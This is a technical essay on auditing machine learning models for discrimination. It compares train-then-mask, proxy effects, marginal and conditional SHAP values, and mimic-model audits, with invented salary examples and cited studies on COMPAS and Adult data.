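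Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, built a simulated hiring dataset in which this happens. Women made up about 34% of the applicants, and experience was the only feature besides gender. When a logistic regression included gender, 27% of the applicants it selected were women. After retraining without gender, that share fell to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. Many suitable women had less experience than suitable men, and the first model had corrected for this by giving maleness a negative weight. Without gender, the model could not distinguish a suitable woman from a less suitable man with the same experience.

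The simulation shows that deleting the column can make things worse, contrary to a common assumption. Because it was designed to demonstrate this effect, it cannot be used to estimate how often the effect occurs.

### Removing the attribute after training

The aware model separates the effects of experience and group membership, while the unaware model mixes them. Žliobaitė therefore proposes training on the full data, including the protected attribute, and then replacing the attribute's term with a constant $c$ that is the same for everyone.

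The demonstration uses ten invented employees. Each earns 1,000 plus 100 per year of education, minus 500 for immigrants, who have less education on average. A regression without ethnicity estimates pay as 602 plus 128 per year of education. With ethnicity included, the regression recovers the true 100 per year, and the developer can then remove the ethnicity term.

Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the attribute "is likely to amplify discrimination", but whether it does depends on the comparison. In these ten records, immigrants earn 760 less than natives on average. The model without ethnicity reduces the difference to 333, and the proposed replacement reduces it to 260. Dropping the column is worse than the replacement here, but better than keeping a model that uses ethnicity.

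The value of $c$ depends on who received the correct salary in the past. It is 0 if natives did, and −500 if immigrants did and natives got a bonus. Žliobaitė suggests an average weighted by group size, here −250, which also keeps the total payroll unchanged. The choice of $c$ shifts every salary by the same amount, but it matters more for yes-or-no decisions because it moves people across the threshold.

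Žliobaitė also draws a conclusion for lawmakers: a ban on collecting data about ethnicity would prevent developers from making this correction.

Similar methods exist in economics and insurance. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had already proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects that loses less accuracy than banning contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a price calculated by replacing $\Pr(s \mid x)$ in the averaging formula with fixed shares, usually those of the whole customer base, so that $x$ no longer affects the assumed group. For an additive rule, this is the same as Žliobaitė's weighted constant. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, also keep protected attributes in the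 loss model, then make the smallest change to its probabilities that stops the price from responding to small changes in those attributes.

### Train-then-mask and its definition of fairness

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extended the approach to yes-or-no classifiers and named it train-then-mask:

1. Train the most accurate classifier on all features, including the protected attribute.
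2. When using it, enter the same value of the attribute for everybody, for example $s = 0$.
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen to give the highest accuracy on held-out data.

They call a classifier fair if it meets two conditions. Two people who differ only in the protected attribute must get the same score, and the classifier must not reverse the aware model's ranking of any two people in the same group. They include the second condition because group membership cannot explain a difference between two members of one group, so the aware model's ranking within a group reflects the other features. A classifier that reverses this ranking has probably changed the weights of those features to make up for the missing attribute.

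For the salary rule, masking leaves $2x$ plus a constant, and $z$ keeps its weight of zero. The group gap is −2. The table compares the gaps, in thousands of dollars, under the two pay rules.

| Model | Pay follows 2x − 3s | Pay follows 2x + 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | −5.0 | 0 |
| Unaware, experience only | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| Unaware, experience and z | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Train-then-mask | −2.0 | −2.0 |

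Masking gives the smallest gap under the first rule and the largest under the second, where it removes the adjustment for career breaks. A strong proxy then helps the protected group, because the model can use it to recover part of that adjustment. We cannot tell from the pay records alone whether a positive effect of $s$ is favoritism or a correction for a badly measured feature.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of target. On recorded pay, which includes the penalty, the masked model has a squared error of 2.25 beyond the noise, worse than either unaware model, so a firm that tests only against its own past decisions will see masking as a loss of accuracy. On salaries corrected to remove the penalty, the masked model's error is zero once $c$ is set to match, compared with 0.45 for the unaware model with experience alone and 1.5 with $z$ added. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*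 (2019) proves more generally that when discrimination only adds an amount that depends on the attribute, averaging the attribute out of an aware model with suitable weights minimizes the error on nondiscriminatory data.

The second fairness condition is weaker than it looks because it concerns only how people are ranked, not the amounts by which their scores differ. The unaware model with experience alone passes, since a slope of 2.6 ranks people exactly as a slope of 2 does, even though it shifts part of the penalty onto experience. The model with $z$ fails because it ranks a former part-timer with five years of experience below a colleague in the same group with four and a half. A classifier that gives everybody the same score also passes, as Ghili and colleagues note.

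The train-then-mask paper illustrates the method's strength with an example of eight college applicants. The protected group has higher test scores and an admission rate of three quarters, against one half for the other group. Yet the college rejected one applicant from the protected group and admitted one from the other group with an identical record. A model trained without the group column would put too little weight on test scores, because most high scorers belong to the group that the college penalizes. A method that equalizes admission rates would have to admit fewer people from the protected group or more from the other. Train-then-mask removes the penalty, which widens the protected group's lead in admission rate.

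### The difference that remains through experience

The gap of −2 that remains after masking comes entirely from the difference in experience. The remaining gap can also be large on real data. In Ghili and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset, a masked linear model still gave favorable predictions to men 9 percentage points more often than to women.

Lindholm and colleagues argue that a remainder of this kind need not involve any proxy effect. In their example, expected insurance claims depend on a single permitted feature, and the protected attribute adds no information once the insurer knows the permitted features. A price equal to expected claims is therefore the same with or without the attribute. It still violates demographic parity, equalized odds and a third common metric, because the permitted features are correlated with the attribute among this insurer's customers. The same price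 would satisfy demographic parity at a competitor whose customers show no such correlation.

This defense seems right if discrimination didn't affect the feature. But if the protected group has less experience because the same firm was slower to hire its members, the remaining 2,000 dollars also results from discrimination, and masking leaves all of it in place. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting such a feature. The developer models how the attribute affects experience, removes that effect, and then predicts pay. In the salary example, this would add half a year to the record of each member of the protected group and subtract half a year from everyone else's, reducing the gap to zero. However, the firm would need to know each person's group when it uses the model. Two employees with the same recorded experience would then get different salaries because of their group, so the firm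 would again be using the attribute directly.

### Separability and estimation

Ghili and colleagues' guarantee applies only to separable classifiers, which combine all the other features into one number before taking the protected attribute into account. The score must also either always rise or always fall as that number increases. Linear and logistic regression without interaction terms meet both conditions, but many other models don't.

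Suppose a year of experience is worth 2,000 dollars outside the protected group and 1,000 within it, while a certificate is worth 1,500 in both. An extra year is then worth more than the certificate outside the group but less within it, so no single group-blind score can reproduce both orders. Masking with $s = 0$ reverses some rankings within the protected group, and masking with $s = 1$ reverses some outside it. Neural networks are generally not separable, and on Adult a masked one reversed about 6% of the pairs within groups, whereas the masked linear model reversed none.

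Separability protects only the ranking, but with salaries the amounts matter. In the earlier model of junior and senior employees, seniority raises the proposed salary by 10,000 dollars if the developer masks with $s = 0$, by 4,000 with $s = 1$, and by 7,000 when averaging over the groups. The choice of mask therefore determines how much seniority is worth, instead of only shifting every proposal by the same constant.

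The method also needs an aware model that has correctly estimated the effect of each column. Estimating these effects is hardest when the protected attribute has good proxies. With $z$ in the data, the firm needs about 2.4 times as many records to estimate the effect of $s$ as precisely as it could without $z$. If $z$ matched $s$ perfectly, no amount of data could separate their effects.

Training methods that shrink or select weights make this worse. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that with two nearly interchangeable features, ridge regression can split the weight evenly, while lasso regression is unstable and may give either one a weight of zero. If $z$ were an exact copy of $s$, ridge would assign about −1.5 to each. Masking $s$ would leave the −1.5 on $z$, with a gap of −3.5. Lasso might put the whole −3 on $z$, in which case masking $s$ would remove nothing.

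Grabowicz and colleagues warn about features that are partly a result of the target, which can make even a precise estimate wrong. Suppose well-paid employees stay longer, and group membership also affects how long people stay. Comparing employees with equal experience can then show a group effect on pay even if the firm paid both groups alike. Masking would correct for a penalty that never existed and leave a distorted weight on experience.

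### Can training with the attribute still treat groups differently?

Some methods use the protected attribute during training to equalize outcomes, but leave it out when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley objected that such methods still treat groups differently, through features that correlate with group membership. In an example of theirs that Grabowicz and colleagues cite, a hiring model of this kind can harm women with short hair, because short hair is associated with men. Gender isn't an input when the model makes decisions, so the model can raise women's selection rate only by rewarding features that are more common among women.

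The salary data show how large this effect can be. Among linear models that use only $x$ and $z$ and have a group gap of zero, the best fit to past pay is about $1.75x + 2.19z$. This model now gives a bonus of 2,190 dollars for past part-time work. One in ten members of the protected group don't get the bonus because they never worked part-time, and one in ten people outside the group do get it.

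The objection applies less to train-then-mask, which isn't designed to equalize outcomes and gives $z$ no weight if the aware model is well estimated. But if ridge or lasso has moved part of the penalty onto $z$, masking the protected attribute doesn't remove that part. It then applies to anyone with the proxy, including people outside the protected group, and not to group members without the proxy.

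## What a contribution score can and cannot prove when features are correlated

The unaware salary model adds 2,600 dollars to its proposed salary for each year of experience, and 600 dollars of that come from the past penalty on the protected group. The model has no column for group membership, but an auditor who knows who belongs to the group can still compute the SHAP value of membership. For a member of the group, this value is exactly zero under one common version of the Shapley value and −650 dollars under another. Both calculations are correct, but they fill in missing features differently, and researchers disagree about which one an audit should use.

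### Marginal and conditional values

A Shapley calculation needs $v(S)$, the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Write $x_S$ for this person's values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for values of all the others, drawn from the data. The marginal version draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of what is known about the person:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

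The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If we know only that an employee belongs to the protected group, the marginal version draws the employee's experience from the entire staff, whose mean is 4.5 years. The conditional version draws it from members of the group, whose mean is 4 years. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

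An auditor can't tell from the name SHAP which version a tool uses. The paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version and then approximated it with the marginal one, which is much easier to compute, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019).

For the unaware model, $f = 2.6x$ plus a constant that cancels out. Its average prediction is $2.6 \times 4.5 = 11.7$. To give $s$ a value at all, the auditor adds it to the list of features alongside $x$. The marginal value of $s$ is exactly 0, because no prediction changes when $s$ becomes known, whether before or after $x$. The conditional value for a member of the protected group takes three steps:

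1. If $s$ becomes known first, the average prediction falls from 11.7 to $2.6 \times 4 = 10.4$, a change of −1.3.
2. If $x$ becomes known first, the prediction is already fixed, and $s$ adds nothing.
3. The average of −1.3 and 0 is −0.65.

Everyone outside the group gets +0.65. Experience gives up some credit in return, and its global score falls from 2.33 to 2.14.

The table repeats the calculation for other models, always for a member of the protected group with four and a half years of experience. The last row shows a new invented model that ignores experience and deducts 1,300 dollars from every member of the group. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

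| Model | Group gap | Marginal value of s | Conditional value of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, 2x − 3s | −5.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Unaware, 2.6x | −2.6 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Train-then-mask, 2x | −2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Flat deduction, −1.3s | −1.3 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

The conditional value is the same for the unaware model and the flat deduction, so an auditor cannot tell from this value whether a model uses the attribute itself or only something correlated with it. The marginal value differs between those two models, but it is zero for both the unaware model and the masked model, even though only the unaware model has shifted part of the penalty onto experience.

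The conditional value doesn't isolate that shift either. Most of the −0.65 remains in the masked model, which weights experience at the true rate. When a model's only input is a feature other than $s$ and the groups are equally large, the conditional value of $s$ is a quarter of the group gap, so it adds no information beyond the gap itself.

### The argument for giving an unread feature no credit

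Janzing and colleagues observe that an algorithm's inputs cause its output in a plain sense, since somebody can enter a different value and see what happens. Changing one input doesn't change the others, so the others should keep their ordinary distribution, as in the marginal formula.

Their example has two yes-or-no features that always take the same value, and a model that outputs the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, including the one the model doesn't use. The marginal version gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

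*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a case closer to an audit. A moving company's model recommends every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the marginal version gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. The conditional version gives 0.05 to each, because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to know that he is a man. Merrick and Taly call this result misleading from a fairness perspective, and they seem right, because the model discriminates by sex alone but half of the credit goes to a respectable job qualification.

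The effect also occurs in real data. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality risk model that did not use body mass index as an input. The index still ranked as important by its conditional values because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

### The argument for counting indirect influence

Redlining is the standard objection to a purely direct audit. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, point out that an audit of direct influence would clear a lender that ignores race but uses zip code in a segregated city. They propose measuring how much the model relies on information about an attribute, wherever it appears in the data. To do this, they "obscure" the attribute by changing the other features as little as possible until nobody could predict it from them. They then run the same model on the altered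 records and measure how much accuracy it loses, or how many predictions change.

Adler and colleagues tested this on a decision tree trained on 6,000 synthetic records, in which feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The tree had a single split, on A. In an audit of direct influence, only A scored as influential. Obscuring any one of the three features reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to roughly 50%, so B and C also scored as influential. On the Adult income data, shuffling the column for sex or race changed almost none of a decision tree's predictions. Obscuring sex changed 13% of the predictions, and obscuring race changed 8%.

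In the salary example, obscuring group membership would adjust experience by the same half-year as the correction that Grabowicz and colleagues recommend. The unaware model's proposals would then change by 1,300 dollars. The masked model's proposals would also change, by 1,000 dollars, so this method also mixes the shifted penalty with the ordinary difference in experience.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for the conditional version of Shapley values, which evaluates a model only on realistic records. In the paper's terms, the conditional version measures a model's dependence on the information in a feature, while the marginal version measures dependence on the feature's place in the formula. Different formulas can give the same predictions. Suppose the column for past part-time work, $z$, matched group membership exactly. The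 rules $2x - 3s$ and $2x - 3z$ would then propose the same salary for every employee, and training could produce either. The marginal value of $s$ for a member of the group would be −1.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The conditional value would be the same under both, which seems the better answer for the people receiving the salaries.

Both sides have run experiments, but the results mostly follow from the definitions. Janzing and colleagues trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and compared marginal and conditional Shapley values with each feature's "true" contribution, which they defined as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For a linear model, that is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison could not have favored the conditional version.

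Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and recorded how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional values of the original model. This shows that conditional values describe which features are predictive in the data, but an auditor may want to know how a particular model uses those features.

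The two versions are better seen as answering different questions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) illustrates this with a model that uses only the first of two correlated features. In court, the model predicts reoffending from a convict's record and does not use race. The convict is entitled to an explanation that gives race no credit. In a hospital, the same formula predicts heart attacks from heart rate and does not use obesity. An explanation that gives obesity some credit may be more useful there, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

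The court example is less reassuring than Michiels and colleagues suggest. Once a firm has deleted a column, the column's marginal value is zero by construction. A court that sees this zero learns only that the column was not an input, which the list of inputs already showed. A convict who suspects that the criminal record works as a proxy for race learns nothing about whether it does.

### Marginal values depend on unrealistic records

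Marginal values share a weakness of permutation importance. When features are correlated, mixing values from different people produces absurd records, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of experience. Training gave the model no information about such a person, so its prediction is more or less arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a case where one column is the product of two others, so drawing it independently of them almost always produces an impossible combination of values.

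Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal values credit the wrong features when features are correlated. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features were instead readings of the opposite value. A model trained to detect these outliers found all of them, so a correct explanation should give the most credit to the first five features. Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. To compute the marginal values, the software mixed features from records with different hidden values, which created new outliers, and averaged over them.

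Unrealistic combinations of feature values do not distort contribution scores in a GAM without pairwise terms or in the linear salary models, because each feature's effect does not depend on the other features. Such combinations are a bigger concern when auditing large tree ensembles and neural networks.

### Conditional values need a second model

For every possible set of known features, the conditional version requires the average prediction among people who share the known values. The Adult data have 14 features, so there are 16,384 sets. For most of them, the data contain few matching people or none. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose height is recorded as 5.879 feet, which may match nobody else.

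Auditors therefore have to estimate these averages with a second model of how the features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues warn that these estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true averages outside simple simulations. Two auditors can get different scores for race from the same lending model because they modeled the relationships between applicants' features differently.

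One variant of the SHAP algorithm for tree models avoids the second model by estimating conditional averages from the number of training records in each branch. Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot credit a feature outside the model, since the trees contain no information about that feature. It would therefore give $s$ a score of zero in an unaware model. In Frye and colleagues' experiment on drug use, the variant's results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones.

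Conditional values also depend on which columns the auditor counts as separate features, so two fairness audits of the same model can produce different numbers. Suppose the firm's data record experience in years and again in months. The unaware model's proposals and the group gap stay the same, but $s$ now comes first in only a third of the orders. Because $s$ adds nothing once either version of experience is known, its conditional value shrinks from −0.65 to −0.43. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a sensitive feature and a harmless one that duplicates it.

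Three of the four people who wrote that critique had also worked on the paper that argued for auditing indirect influence, but they call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

### How the credit grows with correlation

A simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) shows how strongly conditional credit depends on the data. The model outputs its first feature, $X_1$, and ignores the second, $X_2$. Both features are standard normal, with correlation $\rho$. The researchers kept the model fixed and increased $\rho$.

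With no correlation, the conditional values of $X_2$ were close to zero. As the correlation increased, they spread further and further from zero, while the marginal values stayed near it. The algebra explains why. Knowing $X_2 = x_2$ changes the expected value of $X_1$ from 0 to $\rho x_2$, and the Shapley rule gives half of that change to $X_2$:

$$\phi_2 = \frac{\rho\, x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho\, x_2}{2}$$

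At a correlation of 0.85, the unused feature received more credit than the used one for over 30% of 500 simulated records. The formulas imply a share of $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, about 32%, which approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1. Adding correlated features makes the ranking worse. In a test with at least 100 features, all correlated at 0.9, the model's output equaled a single feature on 99.9% of the data, but conditional values ranked that feature first for fewer than half of the records.

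The conditional score for race can rise from one year to the next because the applicants changed, even if nobody touched the model. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a zip code column reveals more about race in a more segregated city. But an auditor comparing the two years can't attribute the change to the model without checking the data.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that draws missing values as the marginal version does but discards unrealistic records. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranked the unused feature first for only 4% of the records. At 0.99, almost no combinations of values count as realistic except the real ones, so the compromise behaves much like the conditional version.

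Michiels and colleagues split the conditional value into a direct and an indirect part. Each time a feature becomes known, the direct part is the change from entering its value into the model, and the indirect part is the change from what that value reveals about features that are still unknown. For the unaware salary model, the direct part of $s$ is 0 and the indirect part is −0.65. For the aware model, the −2.0 in the table splits into a direct part of −1.5 and an indirect part of −0.5. The split distinguishes the unaware model from the flat deduction, whose −0.65 is entirely direct. It does not separate the shifted penalty from the ordinary difference in experience, because both fall in the indirect part.

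Whichever version auditors choose, they should compute the score themselves. A model's owner can make a protected attribute's score misleadingly low, so a score the owner supplies is weak evidence. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) raises this concern.

### Why neither version is a causal effect of race or sex

A marginal SHAP value for sex describes the effect of changing the model's input for sex, which can differ from the effect of actually being a woman. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they mean the causal relation between an algorithm's inputs and its output, and they leave open how the features affect each other in the outside world. Changing the entry for $s$ in the aware model lowers the proposed salary by 3,000 dollars and leaves the employee's experience unchanged. If the employee had actually belonged to the other group,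 their experience might have been different too.

Two firms can have identical records for different reasons. The first was slow to hire members of the protected group, so they have a year less experience, and membership lowers the unaware model's proposal by 2,600 dollars on average. The second hired everybody promptly, but membership is more common among younger people, who have had less time to work. Membership has no effect on the proposal at this firm. Both firms would train the same unaware model, and an audit of either would give a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of −0.65.

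The hospital example has the same weakness. Losing weight will lower the predicted risk only if obesity raises the patient's heart rate, but the conditional value would be just as large if a third condition caused both the obesity and the raised heart rate. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that this value relies on association, and use it because the causal relationships between features are often unknown.

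Some versions of the Shapley value build in causal assumptions. Kumar and colleagues describe one that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the first firm, group membership would then always come before experience and would have a value of −1.3, twice the ordinary conditional value. Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much the auditor already knows about the causes. Chen and colleagues add that in the vast majority of applications nobody knows the full causal structure. To tell the two firms apart, an auditor would have to look into how each hired.

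## Experiments on whether the plots show what a model uses

Anyone could read the salary models' formulas, but a vendor of risk scores usually keeps its formula secret and may not let outsiders run the model on test cases. An auditor may therefore have only a table of scores the model has already assigned. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) worked out how to draw shape plots from such a table and tried the method on two scores whose input features were public.

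### How Distill-and-Compare works

For each person, the table must contain some features, the score, and what happened later, such as a rearrest or a default. It may cover different people from those in the vendor's training data, and it may lack features that the vendor used. The audit has five steps:

1. Put the scores on the same scale as the outcomes. If the score already rises in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, leave it alone. Otherwise, fit a rising curve that converts scores to log-odds.
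2. Train a GAM to reproduce the scores from the features. This is the mimic model.
3. Train another GAM to predict the real outcomes, using the same algorithm, people and features. This is the outcome model.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's shape function from the mimic model's. Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk than the outcomes support.
5. Repeat the training on many random splits of the data and compute a confidence interval for each difference.

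The conversion in step 1 matters because some scores don't rise evenly with the risk they measure. The Chicago Police Department's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting runs from 0 to 500, but the actual risk hardly changes below 350 and then climbs sharply. Without the conversion, a feature that moves people from 100 to 300 would look important in the mimic model and nearly useless in the outcome model.

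Both models see the same people in each split, so chance features of the sample push their shape functions in similar directions. The variance of the difference allows for this by subtracting the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_{\text{mimic}} - f_{\text{outcome}}) = \mathrm{Var}(f_{\text{mimic}}) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{\text{outcome}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_{\text{mimic}}, f_{\text{outcome}})$$

The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Tan and colleagues call it conservative because the method overestimates the variance. Each interval covers a single point on the plot, such as age 50, not the whole curve.

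In the salary example, subtracting the functions can reveal how much of the penalty shifted onto experience, which the contribution scores could not. Suppose the opaque model is the unaware one, which pays 2,600 dollars per year of experience, and the auditor uses past pay as the outcome. The mimic model learns a slope of 2.6 for experience and a flat function for group membership, while the outcome model learns the true rule, $2x - 3s$. The difference between their functions for experience then rises by 600 dollars for each year of experience, which is the shifted part of the penalty.

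However, the subtraction does not reveal a bias that the opaque model repeats from the outcomes. For the aware salary model, the mimic and outcome models are identical, so every difference is zero, even though both models deduct 3,000 dollars from members of the protected group. The auditor therefore has to look at both plots as well as their difference.

### Two checks against known answers

Goel and colleagues proposed a simple score for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police is carrying a weapon. It adds 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in their clothing. Tan and colleagues computed this score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic model on 40 features. The mimic model recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, with a coefficient of zero for every other feature.

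This was an easy test, because the score is an exact sum of three columns in the table. An ordinary linear model reproduced the score just as well. The success is therefore weak evidence that the method works on scores with complicated formulas, although a failure would have disqualified it.

For the Chicago score, the police had released arrest data from 2012 to 2016 with 16 features and stated that the score used only 8 of them. Tan and colleagues deliberately gave the mimic model all 16. It gave weight to those 8 and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so their flat plots in the mimic model don't simply reflect a lack of signal.

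The mimic model's typical error was about 17 points on the 500-point scale. A random forest, which can combine features in more complicated ways, reduced this to 14, so the score has some structure that a GAM misses. Still, the mimic model sorted the features correctly without being given the formula, and this is the better of the two checks.

For race, the result shows only that the score did not use it directly. Tan and colleagues suggest that a flat plot also indicates whether an opaque model is biased by race or gender when neither is an input. This seems wrong when the proxies are in the audit data. The unaware salary model is a counterexample, since experience alone reproduces its proposals and leaves nothing for group membership to explain. In the same discussion, Tan and colleagues warn that removing a protected feature spreads the bias among all the features correlated with it, which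 is a good reason not to take a flat plot as evidence that such a model is unbiased.

### Testing for missing features

A mimic model can also show a group effect that the opaque model doesn't have. Suppose the firm uses the unaware model with experience and past part-time work, $2.25x - 2.20z$, and the auditor's table contains $x$ and $s$ but not $z$. Group membership is then the best available substitute for part-time work, so the mimic model deducts 1,760 dollars from every member of the protected group. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the firm's model uses group membership as an input.

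Tan and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the data. If the opaque model used a missing feature that also helps predict the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model will tend to make errors on the same people, because neither has access to that feature. The auditor therefore checks whether the two models' errors are positively correlated.

For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the stop-and-frisk score, the Chicago score and the ratings of the online lender Lending Club, the intervals included zero or began at 0.01. The COMPAS data, which the news organization ProPublica obtained through a public records request, therefore probably lack something the score uses.

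Other results support the same conclusion. No model that Tan and colleagues trained, including random forests, could reproduce the COMPAS score with a typical error below 2 on its 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1, so a small sample is unlikely to be the main problem. Some caution is therefore needed in interpreting the mimic model's plot for race, which showed more risk for Black defendants than the outcomes supported.

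The test would not detect the missing column in the salary example. Part-time work never affected pay, so an outcome model with $x$ and $s$ makes no errors related to it. The mimic model's errors come from part-time work and the outcome model's come from random noise, so their correlation is zero. Finding no correlation is evidence against missing features that really predict the outcome, but the test can miss a pure proxy.

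### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

Chang and colleagues trained GAMs with several algorithms on the same data and compared the plots. On one dataset, the COMPAS recidivism data, the models used six features to predict whether a defendant reoffended. The standard EBM takes features in turn. Chang and colleagues modified it to create a greedy version, EBM-BF (for "best first"), which always picks the feature that reduces the error most.

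The two versions were equally accurate. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, was 74.3% for the standard EBM and 74.5% for the greedy one, and each varied by about 1.5 points between random splits. The standard EBM showed a clear effect of race, but the greedy one showed almost none. A GAM built from splines (smooth curves) also had an AUC of 74.3% and showed a strong effect of race.

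The models differed on length of stay as well as race. The spline model's predicted risk rose strongly with a defendant's length of stay, but length of stay had no effect in FLAM, a GAM that penalizes every jump in its shape functions.

The greedy version's plot is flat because race and sex have modest effects in these data and stronger features carry part of the same signal. A greedy learner keeps choosing the stronger features, which account for some of the weak attribute's signal. By the time the weak attribute would be the best choice, it has little left to explain, and training may stop before the learner uses it.

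The salary data illustrate this if the penalty is 500 dollars instead of 3,000. A greedy learner that builds its functions from small straight-line pieces would add only to the experience function until its slope reached about 1,780 dollars a year, because until then each addition to experience would reduce the error more. Ignoring group membership would raise the average squared error only 0.05 above the best possible, whereas experience alone explains about 5.5. A learner that stops when held-out error stops improving would therefore gain little by continuing. The standard EBM updates the function for group membership in every round, so the attribute gets a share of the signal from the start.

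Chang and colleagues measured this tendency on ten datasets. They removed all the shape functions from a trained model, put them back one at a time, most useful first, and recorded how quickly the test error fell. They scored each model on a scale where 0 means that one feature accounts for nearly all of the reduction in error and 50 means that the reduction is spread evenly across features. The standard EBM averaged 20.4 and the greedy version 16.2. On the COMPAS data the gap was smaller, 18.3 against 17.0, so a modest difference in overall sparsity was enough to flatten the plot for race.

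Ordinary boosted trees have a related problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated five equally important features with correlations of 0.9. Whichever feature the early trees happened to pick kept an advantage, because later trees fitted the residuals it left. As a single model gained more trees, SHAP importance became more concentrated within the group. Averaging over independently trained models with the same total number of trees prevented this.

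### Losses by group

Chang and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted outcomes for different groups, using cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model assigns a low probability to what actually happened. They then removed race or sex from the standard EBM and retrained it. The table gives the standard EBM's loss on the COMPAS data and the percentage change for each alternative.

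| Group | Defendants | Standard EBM | Greedy EBM | EBM without race | EBM without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.49% | +0.10% | +0.23% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.72% | +0.06% | +0.57% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | −0.02% | −0.01% | −0.23% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.45% | +0.31% | +0.95% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.48% | +6.08% | −1.14% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.26% | +1.39% | −5.32% |
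| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.82% | −0.30% | +0.99% |

The largest percentages behind Chang and colleagues' conclusion that sparse models are unfair to minority groups come from very small samples. Each of the five test sets held 15% of the data, which is about five Asian defendants and one or two Native American defendants. That gives about 23 predictions for Asian defendants in total. Lowering the probability of the true outcome from 50% to 25% in just one of those predictions would produce the 6.48% rise in the group's average loss. The greedy model did better than the standard one for Native American defendants. Removing race made almost no difference for Black defendants, who make up about half of the data.

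The Adult income data have larger groups and give somewhat stronger evidence. Removing race raised the loss by 0.15% overall and by 5.61% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. Removing sex raised the loss by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men. The greedy EBM's loss was 19.05% higher for the 271 people in the category "Other", but it was also 5.27% higher overall, so the two versions were not equally good by this measure on this dataset.

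A higher loss means predictions are less accurate, but not necessarily harsher. These figures also don't show where the signal from race went in the greedy model. To find out, an auditor would compare the average predicted risk of each racial group under both models. If the gap between groups stays about the same while the plot for race goes flat, other features have taken over the effect.

### A correct plot can be poor evidence about the data

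The flat plot for race correctly describes the greedy EBM. That model adds almost nothing for race, so changing a defendant's race in the input would barely change the prediction. But the plot does not establish that reoffending in these data is unrelated to race once the other features are equal, because the standard EBM fits the data equally well and shows a relationship. An auditor judging a model in use needs that model's own plots, even if another model would represent the data better.

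A mimic model's plots describe the mimic exactly, but they describe the opaque model only as far as the mimic reproduces it. The training algorithm also matters, because a greedy mimic model could show a flat plot for race even when the opaque model's score gives race a little weight.

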